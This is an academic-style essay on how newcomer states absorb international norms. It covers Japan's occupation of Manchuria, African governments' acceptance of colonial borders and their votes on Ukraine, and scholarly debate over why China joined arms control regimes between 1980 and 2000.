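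On 18 September 1931, officers of the Kwantung Army, Japan's garrison in Manchuria, blew up a short stretch of a Japanese-owned railway. They blamed the Chinese and used the explosion as a pretext to occupy the region. The cabinet in Tokyo had not authorized this but accepted the result. In 1932 Japan recognized the occupied territory as an independent state, Manchukuo. A League of Nations commission under Lord Lytton found that the new state had not arisen from a genuine independence movement. In February 1933, the League's Assembly endorsed the commission's findings by 42 votes to 1, with only Japan voting against. The Japanese delegates walked out, and a month later their government gave notice that it would withdraw from the League.

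### Did socialization fail, or did it teach a different norm?

If Japan had conformed only to recover its legal rights and win status, its conduct should have worsened once it had recovered those rights and lost hope of winning status. Its treatment of prisoners did worsen. Japan signed the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war in 1929 but never ratified it, and after 1937 its forces killed and starved prisoners on a large scale. For the laws of war, socialization either failed or had never gone deeper than concern for reputation.

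Japan's colonial record was different because it kept expanding after the European powers had begun to disown conquest in the League Covenant. It was arguably still following the rules it had learned in the 1870s. Japanese spokesmen could easily point out that Britain and France still held the empires they had acquired under those older rules.

Manchukuo is hard to reconcile with a simple version of this argument. Japan had annexed Korea openly, but in Manchuria it installed Puyi, the last emperor of China, as head of a supposedly independent state and claimed that the inhabitants wanted the new state. Japanese officials evidently understood the new norm well enough to imitate compliance with it.

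Self-interest also makes it hard to tell whether Japan believed in the colonial norm. Manchuria had coal, iron and farmland, and the army wanted a buffer against the Soviet Union. If a state keeps a norm that benefits it while dropping those that constrain it, this is weak evidence that it has internalized the norm. Japan did persist with expansion after it had become ruinous, even when the United States cut off its oil in 1941. It may have done so out of conviction, but it may equally have done so because the army could not admit defeat.

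The Japanese state was also divided. Unlike the officers in Manchuria, the officials who worked with the League and negotiated the naval treaties had spent a decade learning the norms of the 1920s. Violence at home soon strengthened the military's position. Naval officers murdered the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in May 1932, and party government ended with his death.

Suzuki's argument therefore explains Japan's empire-building from 1874 to 1910 better than its invasion of Manchuria in 1931. International society turned against conquest after Japan had joined, and the Japanese army did not accept the change. Even newcomers that were successfully socialized can face this problem, because the practices they learned on entry may later be prohibited.

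### Borders that African governments did not draw

After 1945, the principle of self-determination opened membership of international society to nearly all peoples, and the standard of civilization fell out of use as a legal term. The new African states inherited borders that Europeans had drawn, often through the middle of a people's territory. Many nationalists wanted to change these borders. In December 1958 the All-African Peoples' Conference, a meeting of parties and trade unions in Accra, denounced the colonial frontiers and called for their early abolition or adjustment.

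Within six years, Africa's governments had taken the opposite position. At a July 1964 meeting in Cairo, members of the Organization of African Unity (OAU), founded in 1963, pledged in *Border Disputes Among African States* (1964) "to respect the borders existing on their achievement of national independence". The preamble describes border problems as a grave and permanent source of dissension, warns of outside attempts to divide African states, and calls the borders "a tangible reality", but does not claim that they were just.

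Algeria and Morocco had already fought over their frontier in 1963, and the conflict became the OAU's first test as a peacemaker, according to Wild's *The Organization of African Unity and the Algerian-Moroccan Border Conflict*. In February 1964, the OAU's ministers congratulated Ethiopia and Somalia on a ceasefire (OAU, *CM/Res. 16 (II)*) and expressed alarm at incidents on the border between Somalia and Kenya (OAU, *Dispute Between Somalia and Kenya*, 1964).

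Most African governments ruled peoples with relatives across a border, so any government that claimed a neighbour's land on ethnic grounds would have invited similar claims against itself. The colonial line served as a focal point because it was usually the only one both sides could identify, and any other line would have had to be negotiated or fought for. The idea had precedents in the Spanish American republics, which had adopted inherited administrative boundaries in the 1820s, and among the European powers, which had avoided fighting one another over colonial territory between 1815 and 1914.

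Somalia and Morocco rejected the Cairo pledge. Many Somalis lived in Ethiopia, Kenya and French Somaliland, so Somalia's government had much to gain from redrawing borders. It had few counterclaims to fear because its own population was unusually homogeneous. Morocco argued that France had detached lands that were Moroccan before colonial rule. A theory based on interests would have predicted that these two governments would object.

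Somalia invaded Ethiopia's Ogaden region in 1977 and lost the war, during which the Soviet Union switched its support from Somalia to Ethiopia. Somalia still entered a reservation when the OAU's *Peace and Security in Africa Through Negotiated Settlement of Border Conflicts* (1986) cited the Cairo decision. In 1964 an OAU commission recommended that Morocco and Algeria form a joint body to look for a solution to their border dispute, and the two countries settled the frontier by treaty in 1972. But Morocco moved into Western Sahara in 1975 and has held most of it since. It left the OAU over that dispute in 1984 and joined the OAU's successor, the African Union, in 2017, although the Union's founding act repeats the Cairo rule.

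Somalia now depends on the norm it once rejected. Somaliland, a former British protectorate, declared independence from Somalia in 1991, and the government in Mogadishu has appealed to territorial integrity ever since. Somaliland also appeals to the Cairo rule. It was an independent state for five days in 1960 before it united with the rest of Somalia, so it can argue that it wants only the borders it had at independence.

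### Fewer conquests and protected weakness

The African pledge was part of a wider change. In *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, Zacher (2001) found that about 80 per cent of territorial wars before 1945 led to a redistribution of territory, compared with about 30 per cent afterwards. He attributes the decline to both interests and ideas, in Western and developing countries. The Western powers had seen what territorial war did to Europe, and the new states wanted to keep their territory.

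The figures alone do not show that a norm caused the decline in conquest. Nuclear weapons and the Cold War alliances also made conquest more dangerous, and industry and trade made land a smaller part of a country's wealth. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) shows that attempts to take over whole countries have become rare, but governments still seize small areas. *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney 2024) adds that peace treaties and declarations of war have also declined or disappeared. A norm about borders does not obviously explain why governments stopped declaring war, so O'Mahoney proposes a broader explanation, that war itself has lost legitimacy.

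Robert Jackson explains why the norm mattered so much to weak governments. In a 1982 article with Carl Rosberg and in *Quasi-States* (1990), he distinguished a state's legal standing from its ability to govern. Several African governments controlled little beyond their capitals, and nineteenth-century diplomats would not have accepted them as states. They survived because other governments recognized them. Recognition gave them a seat at the United Nations, access to aid and loans, and the right to sign contracts for minerals. It also discouraged neighbours from taking their land. Jackson called this protection from outside interference "negative sovereignty", and the ability to provide order and services "positive sovereignty".

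Japan had to demonstrate positive sovereignty before the powers would grant it equal rights, whereas African governments received equal rights first and were expected to develop that capacity later. In many countries this did not happen. Jackson criticized the result because the rule protecting weak states from their neighbours also shielded bad governments from their own citizens.

His account explains why African rulers stayed loyal to inherited borders. A ruler who depends on recognition has little reason to challenge the principle behind it. The account also shows how much the benefit of recognition depended on what other governments believed. The borders were valuable because outsiders had agreed to honour them whatever happened inside, so the norm partly created the interest that kept rulers loyal to it.

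### Rewriting the terms of entry

The new states accepted the rules of membership and also tried to shape new ones. In 1960, when sixteen African countries joined the United Nations, 43 African and Asian governments sponsored a declaration on colonial independence. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 1514 on 14 December, by 89 votes to none. Nine governments abstained, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States.

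The UN Charter had endorsed self-determination in general terms, but it let colonial powers prepare territories for self-government without setting a date. Resolution 1514 removed preparation as a condition for independence, declaring that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". This reversed the standard of civilization, under which a country had to prove its readiness to people who could always decide it was not ready. The resolution also condemned any attempt to disrupt a country's national unity and territorial integrity, so it supported independence for colonies but did not support regions that wanted to leave the new states.

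Amitav Acharya's theory of localization helps explain this selective treatment. In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), he argued that local leaders rework a foreign norm to fit their existing beliefs and practices, rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. They drop some parts and attach others to local ideas. He expected this when leaders think a norm would strengthen their legitimacy without replacing their identity, and when respected local figures can present it as their own. In his Southeast Asian cases, governments adopted the idea of common security through dialogue, which suited their preference for informal consultation, but resisted proposals to relax their rule against interfering in one another's affairs.

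African and Asian nationalists treated sovereignty in much the same way. They were already committed to racial equality and the end of colonial rule, principles that 29 governments had affirmed at Bandung in 1955. They kept the European ideas of legal equality and non-interference but dropped the claim that advanced states could govern backward ones. They also narrowed self-determination within their own borders, where it might otherwise have helped secessionists.

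Localization explains the content of the norm better than its export worldwide. Acharya later used the term "norm subsidiarity" for rules that weaker states make to protect themselves from domination by stronger ones, and resolution 1514 fits that description more closely. Almost every norm also changes somewhat as it spreads, so localization theory predicts little unless researchers can say beforehand which local beliefs will shape the result. In this case they could have predicted some of it, because anti-colonial leaders had spent decades saying what they objected to.

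The newcomers then used the extended norm against its remaining violators. At Cairo, the OAU decided to close its members' ports and airspace to ships and aircraft travelling to or from South Africa (OAU 1964). In 1965 the General Assembly adopted a convention against racial discrimination, with strong support from African states. The convention went much further than the phrase Japan had failed to get into the Covenant in 1919.

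### Whether interest is enough

Self-interest explains much of this history, including why vulnerable governments accepted borders they disliked, why Somalia and Morocco did not, and why leaders who demanded self-determination for colonies denied it to their own minorities. Only four African governments recognized Biafra when it tried to secede from Nigeria during the civil war of 1967 to 1970. Most of the others had regions that might also have tried to secede.

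One of those four was Tanzania, whose president, Julius Nyerere, had promoted the Cairo resolution. He thought that the killing of Igbos, the largest group in Biafra, had ended Nigeria's claim to their loyalty. Nyerere valued the norm but set it aside for a principle he considered more important, which is hard to reconcile with the view that African leaders either calculated their interests or obeyed the norm.

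Strong states are a better test of the interest argument than weak ones, since they have less to fear if states can take territory by force. Tanzania drove Idi Amin's army out of its territory in 1979 and captured Uganda's capital, but annexed no land. In 2002 the International Court of Justice awarded the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, largely on the basis of colonial agreements. Nigeria had troops there, a much larger population than Cameroon and an interest in the offshore oil. It protested but withdrew its troops in 2006 and completed the handover in 2008.

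Self-interest can still explain part of Nigeria's decision to give up Bakassi. The United Nations had mediated, Western governments had witnessed the agreement, and Nigeria wanted to be seen as a responsible regional leader. But long-term self-interest can be used to explain nearly any concession, which makes the explanation hard to test. Bakassi does at least rule out the narrower claim that states respect inherited borders only when they are too weak to move them.

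African governments that breach the norm tend to hide it. Rwanda has repeatedly intervened in the eastern Congo, and United Nations experts have reported that it supports M23, the rebel movement that captured the city of Goma in January 2025. Rwanda has denied controlling the rebels and has not annexed the territory. Like Japan's pretence in Manchuria, the denials show that a government recognizes the norm, though not that it believes in it. They may also limit the damage, because a government that has not claimed land can withdraw without having to renounce a claim.

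### Kenya's speech and the votes on Ukraine

On 21 February 2022, Russia recognized two separatist regions of Ukraine as independent states. That night, Kenya's ambassador to the United Nations, Martin Kimani, told the Security Council that almost every African country had emerged from the end of an empire. "Our borders were not of our own drawing," he said. He argued that if African states had pursued ethnic or religious homogeneity at independence, they would still be fighting bloody wars decades later. Instead, they had settled for the borders they inherited and sought integration across them. He also criticized powerful states, including members of the Council, for breaking international law when it suited them.

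Kenya, a newcomer, was defending an inherited norm against one of the founders of the United Nations. It had no territory at stake in Ukraine, but it had a long-standing interest in the norm because Somalia had claimed Kenya's north-east in the 1960s. Kimani's argument combined principle and interest by presenting the norm as a lesson from African experience.

Other African governments were less willing to take sides. On 2 March 2022 the General Assembly demanded Russia's withdrawal by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Twenty-eight African states voted in favour, seventeen abstained, eight did not vote and Eritrea voted against. In October, the Assembly declared Russia's annexation of four Ukrainian regions invalid, with thirty African states in favour, nineteen abstaining and none against. Judging by the October vote, African governments disagreed more about confronting Russia than about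 whether a state may annex its neighbour's land.

In *The Return of Conquest?*, Tanisha Fazal warned in 2022 that states might use force to change borders more often if the rest of the world let Russia absorb Ukraine. She thought sanctions and international courts could still protect the norm against conquest by punishing aggression. She assumed that powerful governments would want to protect it.

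On 24 February 2025 the United States voted against a resolution that reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity and again called for Russian withdrawal. The UN General Assembly adopted it by 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions. Eight African states also voted against it, including Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, whose military rulers had turned to Russia for security assistance. The change came when one of the most powerful sponsors of the territorial integrity norm had stopped defending it in this case, which is when support based on self-interest would be expected to weaken.

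The fall in support is still difficult to interpret. Washington had opened talks with Moscow, and a government could abstain because it preferred negotiation to another condemnation. Some African diplomats had also complained since 2022 that Western states had shown less concern for sovereignty in Iraq and Libya. A vote on Ukraine mainly affects a government's relations with Russia and the West, and does not change any African border. Nigeria's withdrawal from Bakassi is better evidence of how firmly an African state can hold to the norm, because Nigeria gave up land it already occupied.

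## Interview evidence on China in arms control talks, 1980 to 2000

For *Social States*, Alastair Iain Johnston conducted more than 120 interviews from the second half of the 1990s onwards, according to Ambrosetti, with Chinese participants and with North American, Japanese and Singaporean practitioners. He could therefore ask officials what they believed, which historians of Meiji Japan and of Africa's borders mostly have to infer from what governments did in public. Johnston attributes China's settling into the Conference on Disarmament to mimicking, its acceptance of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and stricter rules on landmines to social influence, and its changed view of the ASEAN Regional Forum to persuasion.

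### Why Johnston chose China

Chinese officials were unlikely converts to arms control. They had long been attached to realpolitik, and they could expect China to become the main rival of the United States. Arms control also limits the weapons such a rival would want.

Johnston also needed a newcomer, since a change of outlook is easiest to see in a state with little experience of institutions. His chapter in Ikenberry and Mastanduno's 2003 volume compares the number of intergovernmental organizations China belonged to with the numbers for the United States, India and the average country. It also calculates the share of multilateral arms control and environmental treaties open to China that the country had joined. By these measures, China started well behind but increased its participation quickly during the 1990s. The figures don't show why China took part, so Johnston relied on interviews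 and documents to find out.

The main theories made different predictions about the Forum. Realists expected no softening. They predicted that officials across the government would treat the Forum as a tool for balancing against American power, stay suspicious of binding commitments and disagree little among themselves. Contractual theories, which explain cooperation by incentives and information, allowed for more cooperative conduct, but only if others rewarded or punished China or if China learned that membership could not hurt it. Johnston's own hypothesis was that the officials who spent the most time in the Forum would come to share its ideas and become its strongest advocates at home. A theory about the interests of China as a whole gives no reason to expect officials to divide in this way.

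He required four things before concluding that persuasion had occurred: a favourable setting, converging arguments, matching conduct, and no threats or side payments. A favourable setting had a small membership, delegates free to use their own judgment, decisions by consensus, and a mandate to discuss rather than legislate. Chinese arguments had to focus less on relative power and more on benefits to the region. China's conduct had to change in ways an observer would not have expected at the start.

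Asia had too few security institutions for Johnston to compare settings that favor persuasion with settings that don't, so he presents the Forum as a test of whether persuasion is plausible. He considers it an easy test because the setting was close to ideal, but also a hard one because China had seemed to be one of the states least open to the message.

### Learning the routine in Geneva

After China took its seat in the Conference on Disarmament, its officials copied some of the arrangements that other members used at home. They learned to produce working papers and to argue on technical grounds instead of making speeches. A small group of arms control specialists developed in the foreign ministry. As the negotiations became faster and more complicated, these specialists acquired knowledge that others in the government lacked and used it to take the lead in coordinating the ministries.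 Gill and Medeiros report in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* that the foreign ministry set up a department in 1997 that dealt only with arms control and disarmament.

Mimicking is hard to distinguish from ordinary need here, because any ministry that takes part in a technical negotiation has to write papers and will eventually hire people who can. Mimicking would explain the change better if China adopted a practice before it had a use for it, or kept the form of a foreign office without its function. Ambrosetti regrets that Johnston's account stops after showing that the new specialists adopted their foreign counterparts' routines.

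The growth of this staff affected later negotiations, whatever its cause. According to Ambrosetti's summary of Johnston, many agencies now had a stake in disarmament, which gave the bureaucracy a reason to keep China in the talks. The specialists also took on the job of looking for compromises when a treaty threatened the army's plans.

### Giving up nuclear tests

The test ban hurt the army and the scientists who designed its warheads. According to Gill and Medeiros, it was the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted verifiable caps on its weapons capabilities. Earlier treaties it had joined, such as those on outer space and Antarctica, did not limit its arsenal or how it deployed its weapons. China had also avoided talks on reductions. In the early 1980s it said it would consider joining them once the superpowers had cut their arsenals by half, but by 1988 it was asking for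 "drastic" cuts instead.

By the time negotiations on a nuclear test ban opened in Geneva in January 1994, the other declared nuclear powers had stopped testing. The Soviet Union had last tested in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992. France broke its pause with six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, then stopped for good. After that, China was the only country still testing, while its diplomats were negotiating the ban. At the end of 1995 it had to oppose a General Assembly resolution calling for a halt, although it had spent decades demanding disarmament from others.

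Much of the criticism came from countries that China could not easily dismiss as Western. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the Lop Nor test site, lodged formal protests, and demonstrators gathered at Chinese embassies in their capitals. President Jiang Zemin said China understood their environmental concerns but denied there was evidence of harm. In July 1996 China carried out its last test and announced a moratorium. In its official statement, the government cited appeals from the many countries without nuclear weapons as one reason.

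This is good evidence for social influence. China had long claimed to speak for developing countries, so their disapproval threatened a status it valued. Johnston found that Chinese negotiators sought compromises that would avoid this disapproval and preserve the country's image as a responsible power. Gill and Medeiros likewise think that international pressure and concern for China's image outweighed deep misgivings among the soldiers and scientists, although they also mention possible long-term gains in security.

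Japan's response complicates the case. After a Chinese nuclear test in May 1995, Japan suspended the grant portion of its aid, and in August it froze government grants for the rest of the year. Some analysts believed that China cancelled a test that autumn to avoid losing more. After the July 1996 test, Japan considered withholding its soft loans too, which made up most of its official funding for China, but took no action. It opened talks late that year on a loan package of about $5.3 billion and agreed in March 1997 to restore the grants.

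The aid cannot explain everything, because China tested again while the grants were frozen. But the loans were a larger incentive, and officials in Beijing could have foreseen that more tests would put the loans at risk. In Johnston's terms, a material penalty accompanied the disapproval. The two came from some of the same governments, and a neighbour's protest carries more weight if the neighbour is also a lender. Ambrosetti makes a similar point when he asks how Johnston can leave bilateral power out of his account of how collective disapproval forms.

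Discussing the Forum, Johnston replies to the broader claim that status is always a route to material power. He argues that no evidence could refute this claim if any benefit from any government at some unspecified time counts as a material motive. This is a fair answer to a vague version of the objection, but it doesn't rule out Japan's grants as a material motive, because they had a date and a condition attached.

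Johnston and Ambrosetti also disagree about how to interpret China's other conduct at the time. Johnston treats China's missile launches towards Taiwan as part of the same relationship with Washington when he judges whether Beijing was seeking material gain from the test ban. Ambrosetti objects that a different part of the army or government may have wanted the launches, or that they may have been meant for an audience at home. If so, the launches are weak evidence of why other officials were willing to sign a treaty.

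China's signature later proved less binding than it looked in 1996. India blocked the test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* recounts that Belgium then adopted the draft as its own and Australia took it to the General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to three. A state that refused to sign would have been one of few. But the treaty could take effect only after 44 named states, including India, had ratified it, and India's proposal to require any 65 ratifications instead had failed. The commentary blames China's stubbornness for keeping the ban from entering into force. A government could therefore win approval for signing while suspecting that the treaty might never bind it. China's decision to stop testing is better evidence of influence than its signature, because it affected the country's weapons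 programme at once.

### Landmines and the limits of disapproval

In the same year China accepted a revision of the landmine protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The revision set new manufacturing standards meant to make anti-personnel mines less dangerous to civilians, including a requirement that ordinary detectors be able to find them. The Chinese army again bore the burden, because it sold mines at a profit, and the diplomats again looked for a compromise. Part of the compromise was a clause that let governments postpone some of the technical requirements for nine years, which China did. China still made a concession, but a smaller one than on nuclear testing.

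China would not go further, and in 1997 it refused to sign the Ottawa treaty, which banned anti-personnel mines altogether. Campaigning groups and sympathetic governments had promoted the treaty outside the usual disarmament bodies, with loud appeals to the public. Ambrosetti thinks the outcome shows the weakness of negotiations that bypass the procedures most governments accept. The United States, Russia, India and Pakistan also stayed out, so the states closest to China in military standing were in no position to reproach it.

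China similarly resisted foreign criticism of its human rights record. Western governments regularly proposed resolutions against China in the United Nations Commission on Human Rights during the 1990s, and many developing countries helped to defeat them. In 1995 a resolution failed by one vote. Beijing could treat this criticism as the complaint of a Western bloc, but it could not treat protests against its nuclear tests that way.

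*Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* (Olson 2012) notes that Johnston included these refusals as cases that might disprove his theory. They arguably support his theory, because social influence should vary with the audience. China gave way when developing countries and nuclear powers were on the same side, and held out when they were divided.

China also stood to lose more from some agreements than from others. The Ottawa treaty would have taken landmines away from the army, whereas the revised protocol let the army keep them. Outside demands on human rights threatened the Communist Party's control of the country. A government that only weighed losses against gains might have made the same choices. The two landmine agreements come closest to a controlled comparison, since they concern the same weapon in consecutive years, but they differed in both their audience and what China would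 have to give up.

### From suspicion to "mutual security"

Johnston's evidence for persuasion comes from the ASEAN Regional Forum, which first met in 1994. Its foreign ministers met for one day a year, and it aimed to develop "habits of cooperation". The Forum's leading idea was common security, which an international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme had set out for Europe in the early 1980s. On this view, states gain more security by reassuring their neighbours than by arming against them.

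The setting met most of Johnston's first requirement. The Forum had 22 members, existed to discuss problems, and could not punish anybody. Its chair declared a consensus without a recorded vote, so Chinese diplomats never had to explain a defeat at home. The same rule made obstruction awkward, because a state that kept blocking agreement appeared to be damaging the whole institution. Members moved sensitive subjects to unofficial meetings, known as Track II, where officials spoke in a private capacity. Chinese officials openly called this private capacity a fiction and went along with it. At first Beijing paid the Forum little attention, and the army, the most likely source of opposition, was not fully involved.

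Before 1994, Chinese analysts described multilateral security talks as largely irrelevant. They expected the United States or Japan to dominate the talks, and feared that other states would unite against China over disputes it preferred to settle with one neighbour at a time. Johnston found these views in both internal and published documents. He then tracked the language and conduct of Chinese representatives year by year.

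| Year | What Chinese officials and analysts argued | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | The foreign minister, Qian Qichen, stressed sovereignty and peaceful coexistence | Objected to working meetings between the annual sessions |
| 1995 | Internal reports still warned against multilateral handling of the South China Sea | Accepted the working meetings and let the South China Sea onto the agenda |
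| 1996 | In November, former ambassador Shi Chunlai used the term "common security" at a Forum workshop | Signed a border treaty with four neighbours in April and offered to co-chair a working group in July |
| 1997 | Officials floated "mutual security" in January, and Qian endorsed it in December | Co-chaired the group in March |
| 1998 | A report for the foreign ministry urged a more active role in the Forum | Published a fuller white paper on defence |

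"Mutual security" was a Chinese version of common security. One participant explained at a seminar with Canadian officials that "for you to be secure, your neighbor had to be secure". By November 1997 an official Chinese paper was describing security as win-win rather than zero-sum. A Chinese radio broadcast that December went further and criticized the old maxim that a state which wants peace must prepare for war. In the 1998 report, a specialist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told the foreign ministry that China's own behaviour was one reason other states worried about its rise.

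These arguments would have been out of place in the Chinese discussions of a few years earlier, so Johnston's second requirement seems to be met. The third is more doubtful. Johnston expects attitudes to change before behaviour, but China accepted the working meetings and the discussion of the South China Sea in 1995, more than a year before anyone in authority spoke of common security. It also offered to co-chair a working group some months before Shi's paper. Perhaps the diplomats had changed their minds earlier and waited until it was safe to say so, or perhaps China made concessions for other reasons and its officials then needed a theory to justify them.

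Some concessions have another explanation. Johnston himself thinks that China's concern for its image among the Southeast Asian states played a critical role in its diplomacy over the South China Sea. China had built a small naval post there, on the disputed Mischief Reef, shortly before the 1995 meeting. Gill and Medeiros explain China's white papers in the same way. The Forum called for annual statements of defence policy in August 1995, and China published a paper on arms control three months later, though American officials had also been asking for one. The second paper came out in 1998, in time for the Forum's meeting in Manila, and a foreign ministry official told an interviewer that the impetus had come directly from the Forum. This confirms that the Forum affected Chinese conduct, but it seems to have done so more through social influence than persuasion.

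### What the officials did behind the scenes

The most interesting evidence concerns the foreign ministry's Asia Department. Its division for regional affairs had as few as eight or ten overworked officers, and a couple of them prepared China's part in the Forum. They were guarded and unused to informal debate when they arrived, but became more relaxed and flexible over several years. More than one foreign diplomat told Johnston that these officers hoped to tie China into regional institutions gradually, until its leaders could not easily get out.

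Chinese officials seem to have protected the Forum from their own government. A senior Canadian official said that Chinese delegates did not report to Beijing any suggestion that Asia should copy the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, which dealt with human rights as well as military matters. Other Canadians said that Chinese diplomats sometimes helped foreign governments word their proposals so that Beijing would accept them. The Chinese officials behaved differently when the army was watching. They had hinted that they might drop a proposal, disliked by many members, to send observers to joint military exercises, but they stuck to it at a 1997 meeting in Beijing attended by many army observers.

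In these stories, Chinese diplomats hid information from their superiors, which they would hardly have needed to do if China's new language had been a plan to deceive foreigners. The stories also fit Johnston's prediction that the officials most exposed to the Forum would become its advocates.

The interviews have weaknesses as evidence. Olson notes that all of Johnston's interviews, which ran from 1996 to 2001, were anonymous. Other scholars cannot go back to the same people or check whether they had a reason to exaggerate. Several of the best stories come from Canadians, whose government had tried to teach Chinese officials about multilateral security and would have been pleased to find that it had succeeded. Negotiators have also long blamed hardliners at home to get better terms. A Chinese diplomat who told a Canadian that the army would never accept a proposal might have been confiding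 in him or bargaining.

Johnston also began the interviews two years after China had joined the Forum, so he could not record what the officers had thought beforehand. He used earlier publications and internal papers as his baseline, and he says that the officers did not enter the Forum with their later, more hopeful view of it. But a ministry may well choose people for such a post because they like dealing with foreigners. The officers' careers also came to depend on the Forum. In January 1998 the Asia Department created a separate division for it, which soon had to defend its responsibilities against the ministry's arms control specialists. Officials in that division had a reason to speak well of multilateral talks whether or not anyone had persuaded them.

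### Was the new language strategic?

Many American officials thought that talk of mutual security was a deception that distracted attention from China's rising military budget and cast American alliances as relics of the Cold War. Ambrosetti generally finds Johnston's use of official statements unconvincing, and thinks Johnston struggles to dismiss the possibility that Chinese leaders joined the Forum to counter American pressure.

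Johnston answers by looking at who used the language of mutual security. If its purpose was to undermine American alliances, the strongest opponents of those alliances should have been its keenest supporters. Instead, its promoters were mainly the foreign ministry's multilateral specialists and somewhat more pro-American analysts, some of whom thought that the alliance with the United States restrained Japan. The strongest critics of the alliance were in the army, which was less enthusiastic about mutual security. In 1995 and 1996, before the new language appeared, the army had also put forward the proposals most obviously directed against American forces.

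This reply explains the origin of the idea better than its use. Johnston concedes that hardliners soon adopted it to attack American alliances. A government can let sincere people develop an argument and then use it for its own purposes, and leaders may have tolerated the specialists for that reason. Johnston suggests that even insincere users may, over time, find it harder to defend policies that conflict with the new language, but the years he studied were too few to test this.

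He takes more seriously the claim that Chinese officials simply learned that the Forum was harmless. They would then have changed their strategy without changing what they wanted. Game theory helps to show the difference. Suppose that a government gains 4 by exploiting a cooperative partner, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if neither does, and 1 if its partner exploits it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, then

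- cooperating is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
- defecting is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*

Defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating whatever the value of *p*, so in a single encounter the government should defect even if it learns that its partner is more likely to cooperate. If the government instead values mutual cooperation at 4 and exploiting its partner at 3, the game becomes a stag hunt. Cooperating is then worth 1 + 3*p* and defecting 2 + *p*, so the government should cooperate whenever *p* is greater than one half. Reassurance can raise *p*, but changing the first game into the second requires a change in the government's preferences.

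Johnston believes that time spent in the Forum changed how some Chinese officials interpreted its work. The Forum's agenda was moving towards measures that might restrict military power, such as notice of exercises and a role for outsiders in preventing conflicts. Officials with a realpolitik outlook should have found this more alarming each year. The specialists found it less alarming, and they worried that colleagues at home would interpret the same news differently. Johnston therefore concludes that the information alone did not reassure them.

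The argument is incomplete because China helped decide how far the agenda moved. When the Forum's planners proposed mechanisms for "conflict resolution", China objected and the ministers settled for "the elaboration of approaches to conflict". In the discussions on preventive diplomacy in 2000, China got stronger language on sovereignty and non-interference into the working paper and, with other states, kept out a Canadian reference to human rights. Under a consensus rule, a wary member can grow more comfortable because the others avoid what would upset it. Olson complains that Johnston paid no attention to how the other participants changed. Chinese and regional views would also have converged if the region had moved towards China.

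The new ideas may not have come from the Forum. Chinese officials repeatedly cited the April 1996 treaty with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, which limited military manoeuvres near their borders and provided for observers. One official said that the term "mutual security" had come from Chinese discussions of that treaty. The treaty grew out of border talks with the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators had brought a model from Europe, and its vocabulary was so unfamiliar that the Chinese side needed it explained as well as translated. Those talks may have involved persuasion, but they also involved hard bargaining over a frontier where both sides kept troops. Johnston's own account therefore suggests that the specialists had at least one source besides the Forum, although he finds it hard to imagine that they could have reached their conclusions outside it.

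The Forum is strongest as a case on the fourth requirement, that there be no threats or side payments. It could not impose sanctions, and Johnston knew of no government that had linked China's participation to trade or aid. The United States, which had the most to offer, was ambivalent about the Forum's value. If Chinese officials changed their minds in any of these four cases, they most likely did so in the Forum.

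This dispute matters for how governments design institutions. George Downs and his co-authors advised them to begin with committed members and admit less committed ones later, on the founders' terms. They doubted that social contact would change what the less committed members wanted. If Johnston is right, a loose body that admits everyone and punishes no one can sometimes do what a strict one does, provided it has enough time and the officials it persuades have influence at home. He admits that he could not trace those officials' arguments through Beijing's secretive decision-making.

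### The American explanation

*Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002) gives a different account, arguing that American incentives and penalties did much to change China's exports of nuclear and missile technology. American diplomats made Chinese officials aware of the problem, offered rewards for joining agreements and threatened sanctions for breaking them. They also encouraged China to write its promises into law and helped develop a community of Chinese arms control specialists. *Reluctant Restraint*, also by Medeiros, again gives American diplomacy a "significant and enduring role".

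Medeiros argues that the effect of American pressure depended on how far China accepted a particular norm, whether its bureaucracy could carry out a promise, and what else its leaders wanted from foreign policy. American efforts achieved more on nuclear exports than on missiles. He describes five successive steps: accepting principles, joining treaties, complying with them, turning them into domestic regulations, and supporting them abroad. He thinks China had gone furthest in the nuclear field.

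China's missile sales to Iran show how American pressure affected its behavior. In October 1987 the Reagan administration stopped easing controls on technology sales to China because Iran had received Chinese Silkworm anti-ship missiles. By the following March, Beijing had privately promised to stop the exports and Washington had agreed to lift the freeze. The issue returned when Iran tested a newer Chinese missile in 1996. In September 1997, a few weeks before Jiang Zemin met Bill Clinton, Qian Qichen reportedly promised the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, verbally that China would end such sales. The following year the CIA told Congress that the sales had apparently stopped.

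China's nuclear trade with Iran is even clearer evidence of American influence. China argued that its exports were legal under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which permits peaceful cooperation with members that accept inspections, and at the time the International Atomic Energy Agency had found Iran in compliance. The United States still wanted the trade to end. It offered to put its nuclear cooperation agreement with China into effect, and according to Gill and Medeiros the trade shrank and perhaps ended. Respect for the treaty cannot explain this change, since the treaty did not require China to reduce the trade.

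The missile cases show how narrowly China could interpret a promise. In the early 1990s it agreed to observe the original guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of supplier states that restricts exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. In return, the United States lifted sanctions. China probably did not deliver complete missiles above that range to Iran, but its companies kept selling guidance equipment and production technology. Beijing had never accepted the annex that lists controlled components. It could also say that the help was for a missile with a range of only 180 kilometres.

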